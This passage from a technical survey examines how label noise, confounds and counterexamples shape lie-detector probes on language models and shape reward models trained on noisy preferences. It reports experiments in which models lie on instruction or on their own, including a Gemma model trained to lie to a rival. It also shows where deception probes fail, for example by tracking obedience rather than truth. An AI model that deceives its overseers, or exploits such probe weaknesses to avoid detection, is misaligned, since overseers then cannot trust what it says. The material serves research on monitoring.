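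*Rift* (2026) argues more directly for a shared linear signature. A probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with a mean AUROC of 1.000, and probes also transferred between model families. Translation can leave the way of lying unchanged, so transfer across languages is weaker evidence of generality than transfer across motives for lying would be.

### Off-policy and synthetic data

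Nearly all of Hollinsworth and colleagues' transcripts are off-policy, meaning that the monitored model did not write them. A team can use one off-policy dataset for many models, but the text can add a confound. If the monitored model wrote the honest answers and another model wrote the lies, a probe can learn to recognize unfamiliar writing. Where Hollinsworth and colleagues had models produce their own lies, they added off-policy examples to the same families to prevent this. Their probes did transfer to text the monitored models wrote. Measuring what the probes lost by training on other models' text would require an on-policy dataset of the same size.

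Synthetic examples have similar risks. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that adding a few model-written positive examples improved their probes, but adding too many made them worse. This is likely because the generator's style begins to predict the label.

Google has applied lessons from partly synthetic data to probes that screen requests to its Gemini models for misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work on detecting cyberattacks. Experts labeled the short prompts, while the longer conversations, both malicious and harmless, were synthetic. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts when trained only on short ones. Adding long prompts cut this to 1% but made training 22 times as expensive. A redesigned probe that looks for the most suspicious short stretch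 of text missed 3% without training on any long prompts.

Changing the probe can therefore replace some variety in the training data when the team knows what will differ, such as length. But the same redesigned probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included synthetic attacks of that kind. Kramár and colleagues found that no method was best on every type of test data, and conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable design and diverse training data.

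### Spontaneous lies and noisier labels

One study of deception suggests that label noise itself may help. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to tell with spontaneous lies, which it told because the scenario gave it a reason to. A probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 98% balanced accuracy on instructed ones, while the best result in the other direction was 89%. The labels for instructed responses came from the prompts, while a language model labeled the spontaneous ones and presumably made some mistakes. Luikham suggests that these noisier labels may have made the probe rely less on features specific to the setting, but did not test this.

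Part of the asymmetry comes from the test sets. Spontaneous lies were harder for every probe, and even a probe trained on them reached only 93% accuracy. The two transferred probes kept 98% and 96% of the accuracy of probes trained in the test setting, which is a small difference.

The rest could be due to a confound rather than noise. In the instructed data, every lie follows a command to deceive, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting the command. Spontaneous lies and honest answers both follow prompts with no such command, so a probe trained on them cannot use this shortcut. Randomly flipping some labels in the instructed data would distinguish the two explanations. If noise helped, transfer to spontaneous lies should improve, whereas under the theory of random flips it should stay the same or get worse.

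## Examples chosen to break a confound

A confound that every domain shares, such as a command to lie, remains after pooling the domains or randomly flipping labels. Correctly labeled counterexamples can remove it, such as examples in which a character tells the truth despite an instruction to deceive.

### What counterexamples do to the direction

In the original toy model, let counterexamples make up a share $m$ of the data, so that $\gamma = 1-m$. The confound's coefficient in the mean difference, $2\gamma-1$, becomes $1-2m$. All the labels are right, so the concept's stays at 1:

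$$v_{\text{MD}} \propto a\,t + (1-2m)\,b\,s, \qquad \cos(v_{\text{MD}}, t) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + (1-2m)^2\,b^2}}$$

With $a = b = 1$, the cosine rises from 0.71 without counterexamples to 0.95 when they make up a third of the data. Flipping a third of the labels at random would shrink the concept and the confound equally, so the cosine would stay at 0.71.

Logistic regression can do better still. If the confound always agrees with the label, it never varies within a class. Counterexamples make it vary, with a variance of $4m(1-m)\,b^2$. The covariance correction divides the weight in each direction by the variance there. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the corrected direction is

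$$w \propto \frac{a}{\sigma^2}\,t + \frac{(1-2m)\,b}{\sigma^2 + 4m(1-m)\,b^2}\,s$$

Counterexamples thus reduce the confound's weight by both shrinking the numerator and enlarging the denominator. The table uses the toy model's usual noise, $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Share of counterexamples | Mean difference: angle from the concept | Covariance-corrected: angle from the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 45° |
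| 5% | 42° | 27° |
| 10% | 39° | 18° |
| 20% | 31° | 10° |
| One third | 18° | 4° |
| One half | 0° | 0° |

At 10%, logistic regression itself comes closer than the corrected direction, since the $t + 0.23\,s$ computed earlier is 13 degrees from the concept.

The gain appears on texts where the confound always predicts the wrong label. Without counterexamples in the training data, both directions in the table classify 50% of these texts correctly. When a third of the training data are counterexamples, the mean difference classifies 90% correctly and the corrected direction 97%.

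Adding counterexamples helps only up to a point, because the confound's coefficient turns negative once they exceed half the data. For a probe trained only on characters who disobey their instructions, "be honest" would count as evidence of lying. Counterexamples to one confound also would not weaken a second confound that still agrees with the label in those examples.

### When two labels are identical

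Without any counterexamples, the data cannot settle what a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer that the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either. On rival trials they are always opposite, which means that for any such probe

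$$\text{AUROC for the required answer} = 1 - \text{AUROC for the true bit}$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival on every test trial. A probe trained only on ally trials ranked the true bit almost perfectly backward on rival trials, with an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000. About half of the second probe's training examples were counterexamples, the share at which the confound's coefficient in the toy model is zero.

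The second probe also had twice as many examples, and no experiment controlled for this difference. But adding more ally trials could not have separated the two labels, because the labels never differ on those trials.

Identical labels do not guarantee a bad probe. In two other runs, probes trained only on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. Small changes in the training data can determine whether a probe works on rival trials. Jayabahu tested two probes on one version of the prompt, one trained on that version and the other on a different version. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the first scored 0.080 and the second scored 0.986.

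A score far below chance is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth. One weakness of the game as a model of lying is that the prompt states the bit outright, so the successful probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt instead of anything like a belief.

### Negated statements

An early example of this problem involved truth probes and the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks to recognize true statements from the activations of LLaMA-30B. Accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts, a topic missing from the training data, but 37% to 41% on negated scientific facts. They then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. There may have been too few negations,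 which made up just over 3% of the enlarged training set. In a mean difference, that share would leave 93% of a confound.

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that adding data can fully solve the problem. People can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, so a probe might track "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" without anyone noticing. They add that wrong labels could make this worse. If the errors follow popular misconceptions, a probe for common belief will fit the labels better than a probe for truth.

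Marks and Tegmark used far more negations, adding a negated version of their whole set of city statements. Text probability correlates with truth in opposite directions in the two halves, so the correlations largely cancel, averaging about 0.11. Probes trained on both halves did better on other datasets, although most of the improvement was on other negated statements. In a second experiment, they started with statements that one number is larger than another and added statements that one number is smaller than another. This also raised average accuracy on other subjects, such as cities and companies. The second result is more convincing because the added data did not resemble the test data.

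The steering results were mixed. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding negated city statements raised the mean difference's effect on the model's judgments of Spanish translations from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, although they had made probes more accurate on the same translations. Marks and Tegmark call this drop surprising and do not explain it.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains the failures on negation with two directions. One separates true statements from false ones however they are worded, and the other reverses when the statement contains "not". The toy model has the same form if $z$ equals $y$ for plain statements and $-y$ for negated ones. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels the second direction. The paper's detector, trained on both kinds, classified simple statements with 94% accuracy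 and more complex lies with 95%.

### Truth against obedience

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski and colleagues, including Bürger, found that balancing negations had left a different confound in place. They collected 8,916 responses from Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from *Harry Potter*. The prompts described the character without dictating any answers. Von Klinski and colleagues count the false answers as lies because they contradict what the model says by default, even if the character would believe them.

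In this form of the test, the prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's. Honest-or-dishonest instructions have the same flaw, and *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes them as the standard training data for deception probes. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which both answers follow the character's prompt. In that version, the false answer is both what the model would naturally write and what the prompt calls for, so a probe that tracks either feature will rank the answers backward.

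Three smaller tests set truth against one suspected confound at a time:

- For likelihood, the model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn the points and most earlier answers are wrong. It then considers the next wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- For persona belief, the model plays someone who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.
- For compliance, the prompt demands a number in square brackets. The right answer is in parentheses and the wrong one is in square brackets. Other prompts swap the two kinds of bracket.

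The researchers tested eight earlier linear probes, one of them also in a version adapted to chat. The table gives their AUROCs on Llama.

| What the probe learned from | Role-play, separate prompts | Role-play, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain and negated | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
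| Honest or dishonest instructions (principal components) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (logistic regression) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
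| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe, with instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes score well with separate prompts. With a shared prompt, the logistic probe trained on instructions falls from 0.862 to 0.438 and the "Did you lie?" probe from 0.901 to 0.328. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when both answers were under the assistant's prompt instead, so unfamiliar text is not the main reason for the drop.

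The compliance test is the hardest. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on it. The exception, trained on "Are you being deceptive?", was inverted on ordinary role-play and persona belief. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models link lying with disobedience because developers train them to be honest. In the toy model, a mean difference computed from data with no counterexamples falls below chance on reversed data once the confound is stronger than the concept.

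The DolusChat probe has by far the most training data in the comparison, but the lowest compliance score on Llama, 0.032. More examples give a more precise estimate of the same mixture of truth and obedience. How the examples are paired seems to matter more. Each DolusChat prompt has both a truthful and a dishonest reply, which probably explains why the probe held up so well when the role-play answers shared a prompt.

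Probe performance also depends on the model. Trained on the same DolusChat data, the probe scored 0.989 on compliance for Gemma 3 and 0.355 for Gemma 4. Two other probes were trained on nearly identical honest-or-dishonest instructions. With a shared prompt, the one based on principal components did much better than the other on Llama (0.824 against 0.438) and much worse on Gemma 3 (0.201 against 0.613). As in Jayabahu's game, data that leave a confound in place can produce very different probes, and a team cannot predict which it will get.

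### One added format

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. A third of the examples are plain statements, a third are negated statements, and a third are questions with an instruction to answer falsely. For example, one prompt combines an instruction to always answer "No" with the question of whether oxygen has the symbol O. The replies include both "Yes" and "No", each labeled by whether it is true.

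In this last third, the true reply always goes against the request. It is also the unlikely reply, because all three models assigned the obedient one more than 99% of the two replies' combined probability. If the true statements in the rest of the data are the obedient ones, as a request to "state a fact" implies, then $m$ is one third. With that value, a mean difference in the toy model falls below chance on reversed data only if the confound is more than 1.73 times as strong as the concept.

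With a shared prompt, the new probe scored 0.976 on Llama, compared with 0.885 for the chat version of the older probe, which is otherwise similar. The researchers also changed the older probe one step at a time:

| Probe | Role-play, shared prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain and negated statements | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Reads the end-of-turn token instead of the statement's last token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
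| Puts the statements in a chat | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Adds instructions to answer falsely | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| Adds facts about chemical symbols | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement on role-play came from reading a different token, a change unrelated to the training data, and the counterexamples added 0.09. The counterexamples account for nearly all of the improvement on compliance. They may also matter more on other models. The chat version of the older probe scored 0.668 on Gemma 3 and 0.215 on Gemma 4 with a shared prompt, while the new probe scored 0.900 and 0.988.

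The added format also introduced yes-or-no questions and one-word answers, and the researchers did not run a control that added the same questions without the instruction to answer falsely. Familiarity with questions might explain part of the 0.09, but it is unlikely to explain a jump from 0.105 to 1.000 on a test about brackets.

That jump is also real generalization, because the training data contain no arithmetic or formatting rules. But von Klinski and colleagues chose the new examples with these confounds in mind, and they say the perfect scores on the three small tests are unsurprising. The role-play results are better evidence, and the new probe's scores there are imperfect. On Gemma 3, it scored only 0.693 on the wizard's answers with a shared prompt. Fictional characters were the hardest for it on every model, perhaps because models learn so much about fictional worlds that the invented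 facts become entangled with real ones.

### Confounds that nobody has identified

A team can build counterexamples only for confounds it suspects. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also separated the role-play answers perfectly when they had separate prompts, but its score fell to 0.171 when they shared one. None of the three tested confounds seems to explain the drop, and the researchers conclude that others probably remain.

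The model may be answering the follow-up question in character. A flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is flat would not call that a lie. If so, rewording the question is unlikely to help. Cooney and colleagues, who developed the probe, trained two other versions, using questions about whether the model was being honest and whether its answer was truthful. On their varied deception data, both had a median balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the original. Training on data in which characters defend their false beliefs, with labels based on the facts, would directly test whether the model is answering in character.

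Counterexamples can also bring in a new confound. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an honesty probe for Mistral-7B built with Zou and colleagues' method. The probe detected lies but also flagged fiction, correct computer code and simple reasoning. Adding pairs with a story as the honest half and a lie as the dishonest half stopped the false alarms on fiction for logistic regression, but not for principal components or the mean difference.

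The covariance correction explains the difference. Story-like writing appeared only among the honest examples, so it became a confound itself, and a mean difference includes it in proportion to its strength. But the honest examples now varied widely along that direction, from dry facts to science fiction, and logistic regression gives less weight to a direction that varies so much within a class. The instructions to answer falsely prevent this confound because each prompt appears with both a true and a false reply.

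The improvement on fiction did not carry over to reasoning questions, which the probe still flagged. Each counterexample corrects the confound it contradicts, and another false trigger may need its own examples.

### Edited text and the need for variety

Before probes became popular, researchers on language understanding tried to break confounds by editing examples. In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues had people change as few words as possible to reverse an example's label, so that the unchanged text would no longer predict it. The edited copies make up half of the combined data, so in the toy model every unedited confound should fall to zero.

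The difficulty is that an edit may leave part of the concept alone too. Suppose the concept has two parts, with directions $t_1$ and $t_2$ and strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the edit reverses only the first. In the original, both parts and the confound agree with the label. In the edited copy, which has the opposite label, the first part agrees with it and the other two disagree. Averaged over both,

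$$v_{\text{MD}} \propto \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_1 t_1 + a_2 t_2 + b\,s\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_1 t_1 - a_2 t_2 - b\,s\right) = a_1 t_1$$

Choosing examples to remove a confound can also remove part of the concept. For example, if a team turned honest reports into lies by changing only the numbers, the resulting direction would represent wrong numbers and might miss a lie told by omission.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, prove that a linear model trained on edits covering too little of the concept can do worse on new data than one trained on unedited examples. They tested this on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on sets of 1,400 examples. When all the training edits inserted words,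 the model's accuracy on other inserted-word edits was 79%, compared with 75% after training on ordinary examples. Its accuracy on edits that added or removed a negation was 55%, compared with 69% after ordinary training.

More varied edits fixed some of this. Joshi and He held the number of examples at 1,400 and found that accuracy on a different dataset rose as they included more types of edit. Because quantity stayed the same, this shows the value of variety more cleanly than most of the probe experiments do. The variety was in how the examples broke the confound, and every label was correct.

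Collecting more edits of the same kinds helped less. Edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. RoBERTa reached 70% on a different dataset when trained on the full edited dataset, compared with 74% when trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Joshi and He think people making edits fall back on a few habits, so the variety of edits grows more slowly than the dataset.

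Those habits also strengthened an existing confound. People often made one sentence contradict another by inserting "not", so the model learned to associate negation with contradiction. On examples that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 56% after training on edited data and 63% after training on ordinary data. Negation had broken a confound in truth probes because "not" appeared in both true and false statements, but here it appeared mostly with the contradiction label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, also warns that edited examples can improve generalization but may introduce new spurious features.

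*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) used retrieval to avoid the habits people bring to editing examples. The system finds naturally occurring text related to an example, and a language model uses that text to edit the example. The edits were more varied, and training on them improved results on new kinds of data in inference and sentiment tasks more than other ways of adding examples did.

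A team can also break a confound by recombining existing text instead of editing it. For their shared-prompt test, Von Klinski and colleagues placed the assistant's true answers under a character's prompt. Reward-model developers can similarly pair a prompt with responses written for other prompts. With the 500 honesty pairs, a team could put each reply, true or false, under both instructions and label it by its content. The instruction would then match the label exactly half the time.

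## Noisy and mixed preferences in reward models

Reward models are trained on pairs of responses in which a person or model has chosen the better one. These annotators make mistakes, disagree about what "better" means, and often favor longer answers. A preference dataset can therefore contain label flips, off-target examples and a length confound together, and it is usually much larger than the datasets used for probes and steering vectors.

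### Random flips and the size of score gaps

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model. It holds that if the true scores of two responses differ by Δ, annotators prefer the better one with probability σ(Δ). If each label then flips with probability ε, this rate changes just as a probe's predicted probabilities did, to

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

Flip rates below one half preserve the order of the two responses, as they did for probes. But with a flip rate of ε, the rate at which labels favor one response never exceeds 1 − ε, so a model that matches this rate exactly learns a reward gap of at most $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 1.39 at ε = 0.2.

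| True gap Δ | Win rate with clean labels | Win rate at ε = 0.2 | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 80% | 1.39 |

Large score gaps shrink the most. This is harmless if a developer only uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses, because only the order matters. In reinforcement learning the size of the gap matters too, since training weighs the score against a penalty for moving away from the original model. A response with a true advantage of 4 should get four times the bonus of one with an advantage of 1, but after the shrinkage it gets only 2.3 times as much.

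The ceiling is exact only for isolated pairs, because when pairs share responses, the gaps between their scores have to add up. Suppose response A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, so A beats C by 4. The table gives learned gaps of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, but no three scores can produce all of these gaps. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the best compromise is 0.79 for each short gap and 1.58 for the long one, which still ranks the responses correctly.

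A reward model that fits individual labels can become far more confident than any realistic rate of agreement among annotators would justify. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences. On RewardBench, a test in which the model must pick the better of two responses, it got 433 pairs wrong. In those pairs, it scored the worse response higher by 3.8 on average and by about 20 at most, which corresponds to odds of 485 million to one.

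### Experiments with wrong preference labels

Afsharrad and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the labels in HelpSteer2, which run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). In one condition, they moved some labels up or down by one level. In the other, they replaced labels with random ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a loss that learns the boundaries between the levels, then tested the models on RewardBench and a similar test, RM-Bench, both of which cover subjects such as chat, reasoning and safety.

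| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, shifted labels | RewardBench, random labels | RM-Bench, shifted labels | RM-Bench, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 | 0.673 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 | 0.669 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.655 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 | 0.647 | 0.452 |

The shifts did little damage because they change the recorded strength of a preference without reversing it. A label of +1, for example, becomes 0 or +2. A random label reverses the preference three times in seven and records a tie once in seven, so replacing half of the labels with random ones reverses about 21% of them. This lowered the RewardBench score by 0.086.

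The only hint of a benefit is the rise from 0.654 to 0.673 on RM-Bench after mild shifts, and Afsharrad and colleagues do not consider differences of this size meaningful. On RewardBench, shifting every label gave a better score than shifting three quarters of them, so the scores evidently move by a few points for no systematic reason.

RM-Bench also sorts its pairs by style. The better response is plainer in the hard pairs and more elaborate in the easy ones. With clean labels, the model got 42% of the hard pairs and 86% of the easy ones right, so it already relied on style. With half the labels random, it got 35% and 89%, as expected if noise strengthens a confound. But with three quarters of the labels random, the hard score returned to 41% and the easy score fell to 77%, so the evidence is too erratic to settle the question.

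The same paper contains an indirect test of fresh label noise. One older way to use graded preferences is to give a strong preference a target of, for example, 95% and a weak one a target of 65%. On average, this is equivalent to flipping 5% of the strong labels and 35% of the weak ones anew at every step. Across three language models and two datasets, this method averaged 0.74 on RewardBench. Two other simple methods are to require a larger gap for stronger preferences, which averaged 0.75, and to give them more weight in the loss, which averaged 0.77. The ranking differed between models, but these results provide no evidence that softening the labels makes reward models more general.

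Theory predicts that noise mainly costs data. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They assume that the activations for the two kinds of example form two clusters, and let γ measure how tight the clusters are. The number of examples needed to keep the error low then grows at least in proportion to

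$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ also governs the mean difference, so a given flip rate wastes the same share of the data in both cases. If the clusters are tight and far apart and data is plentiful, the error stays near zero until the flip rate gets close to one half.

Im and Li checked this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express some attitude. Accuracy was more robust to noise for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average activations of the two classes were 18.3 apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were 5.1 apart. Noise never improved accuracy, but the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the experiment could not have shown better transfer to new datasets.

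In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges to label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels, used them to pick the best of many responses, and scored the chosen responses with the large model. The gain in score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs. When a third of the labels were wrong, the curve had the same shape but fit slightly less well ($R^2$ of 0.95 instead of 0.99 for the smallest model).

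The researchers drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model itself rather than flipping labels at random. As a result, 33.6% of the labels disagreed with the true scores, presumably mostly on close calls. These errors help show how much better one response is than another, since a response that wins 60% of the time is slightly better and one that wins 95% of the time is much better. Noiseless labels show only which response is better. A reward model fitted to the noisy labels can therefore recover the full gap Δ, without the compression in the first table.

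The slow growth of $\sqrt{\log M}$ also implies that random flips do little harm once a dataset is large. If 20% flips reduce 300,000 pairs to the equivalent of 108,000, as they would for a mean difference, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ falls from 3.55 to 3.40. This drop is about 14% of the gain from going from 600 pairs to 300,000. The test prompts were new but of the same kind as the training prompts, so this experiment does not measure generality either.

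Comparisons on which annotators are nearly split still limit how well a reward model can pick the best response. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much worse the model's top-scored response can be than the best one. The bound is proportional to $E^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$, where $E$ is the squared error of the learned scores and α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when annotators' preferences are clearer. With $E = 0.001$ and constants omitted, the bound is 0.1 at α = 0 and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1.

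### Annotators with different criteria

Estimates of label noise vary widely across public preference datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, which flagged 4% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The paper scores each response separately, so a mediocre response that beat a terrible one can look mislabeled. Some of the flagged labels may also be correct by a criterion that Cleanlab does not take into account.

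In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. If someone asks how to pick a lock, the first criterion favors clear instructions and the second favors a refusal. When a reward model is trained on all the comparisons together, the labels show which response annotators chose but not which criterion they used.

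Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from such a mixture. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of annotators who prefer response $a$ to response $c$, and let $\hat u(a)$ be the learned score. If the dataset compares all pairs equally often and the model can assign any scores, the best fit without regularization satisfies, for every response $a$,

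$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\bigl(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c)\bigr) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The wins that the model predicts for $a$ must add up to $a$'s actual wins. This predicted total rises with $\hat u(a)$, so a response with more total wins gets a higher score. The model therefore ranks responses by their average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

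The Borda count can give first place to a response that most people would not choose. The following shares come from an example in the paper, applied here to three replies to a request for feedback on a bad poem.

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Blunt | Tactful | Evasive |
| 30% | Tactful | Evasive | Blunt |
| 10% | Evasive | Tactful | Blunt |

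The blunt reply is the first choice of 60% of annotators and beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. The tactful reply wins 40% of the time against the blunt one and 90% against the evasive one, for an average of 65%. The reward model ranks the tactful reply first, with a score of 1.17 to the blunt reply's 1.03 when the evasive reply's score is set at 0.

Without the evasive reply in the dataset, the blunt reply would rank above the tactful one. Which of two good responses ranks higher can therefore depend on which poor, off-target responses the dataset includes. Random flips, by contrast, do not change the ranking. At ε = 0.2, the average win rates become 56% for blunt, 59% for tactful and 35% for evasive.

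Comparisons also do not record how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about grants for poor students, while a few users badly need that information. The reward model learns to favor responses that leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover the response with the highest average benefit from comparisons alone. Unlike disagreement about criteria, independent noise with the same distribution for every response averages out, so the learned order matches the order of average benefit.

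Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF by training three reward models. The jailbreak rate is the share of manipulative prompts for which the model scores a harmful response higher than a safe one.

| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

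The mixed model is broader in that it does tolerably on both criteria, but each specialized model beats it on its own criterion. The 72.6% accuracy also limits how many labels could have been flipped at random. If 39% of the helpfulness labels had been flipped at random, no model could agree with more than 61% of them, so many of the labels that Cleanlab flagged must have another explanation, at least in the helpfulness half of the data.

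Mixed data became more useful when the model represented the disagreement instead of averaging it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each response, without showing it which criterion lay behind each label. A harmful but helpful response gets a wide range because it is preferred in one half of the data but not the other. When they judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range, the jailbreak rate fell to 13.4% and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

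### Millions of forum votes

Votes on internet forums are preference data that is easy to collect, and voters surely judge by many criteria. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one, and tracked how the loss on other preference tests changed as the training data grew.

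| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: spot a planted error or an off-topic answer | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Objective: prefer the correct answer in code, mathematics or science | No improvement | Improved on two of six tests, worsened on some harder ones | Improved on all six |
| Subjective: agree with human or AI judges about overall quality | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

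Wang and colleagues attribute part of the last result to style. In the StackExchange data, the preferred answer is more often the longer one. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer was preferred but only 57% of pairs in which the shorter one was. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. On some of the subjective tests, however, the judges favored longer answers, so a model that gave length less weight scored worse.

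Pairs in which the shorter answer won are natural counterexamples to the length confound. Once the model had learned to favor long answers, it could lower its loss further only by learning what makes some short ones win. It also saw each pair only once, so it could not memorize the counterexamples the way the linear classifiers of Bayat and colleagues did. The model's predictions correlated with length more strongly than the votes did, but this gap generally shrank with more data and larger models.

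Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources and tested it on five sets of benchmarks. Average accuracy was 62% for Reddit, 63% for Quora and 72% for StackExchange. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone also gave 72%. With the number of pairs fixed, including dozens of other subjects therefore had no measurable benefit, whereas the choice of site changed accuracy by up to 10 points. This resembles the finding of Natarajan and colleagues that changing the facts in honesty pairs hardly matters. StackExchange voters probably reward much the same thing in every subject, a correct answer.

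Forum votes include errors, but Wang and colleagues did not compare them with a cleaned set, so the results don't show that noise helped. They do show that a large, rough dataset makes a good starting point. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2's roughly 7,000 human comparisons, with and without training it on the forum votes first. On OffsetBias, a test with well-written but wrong or off-topic answers, the forum training raised accuracy from 79% to 87%. When they fine-tuned on 800,000 comparisons instead, it raised accuracy only from 83% to 86%. The 72-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the same 800,000 comparisons, did no better with the forum training than without it.

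### Weighting examples from varied sources

A team with several sources of uneven quality can try to learn how much each example should count. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, do this with a small, trusted set of comparisons from the domain they care about:

1. Train the reward model for a while on the weighted examples.
2. Work out, by differentiating through those training steps, how a change in each example's weight would have changed the loss on the trusted set.
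3. Raise the weights of examples that lower this loss, reduce the weights of those that raise it, and repeat.

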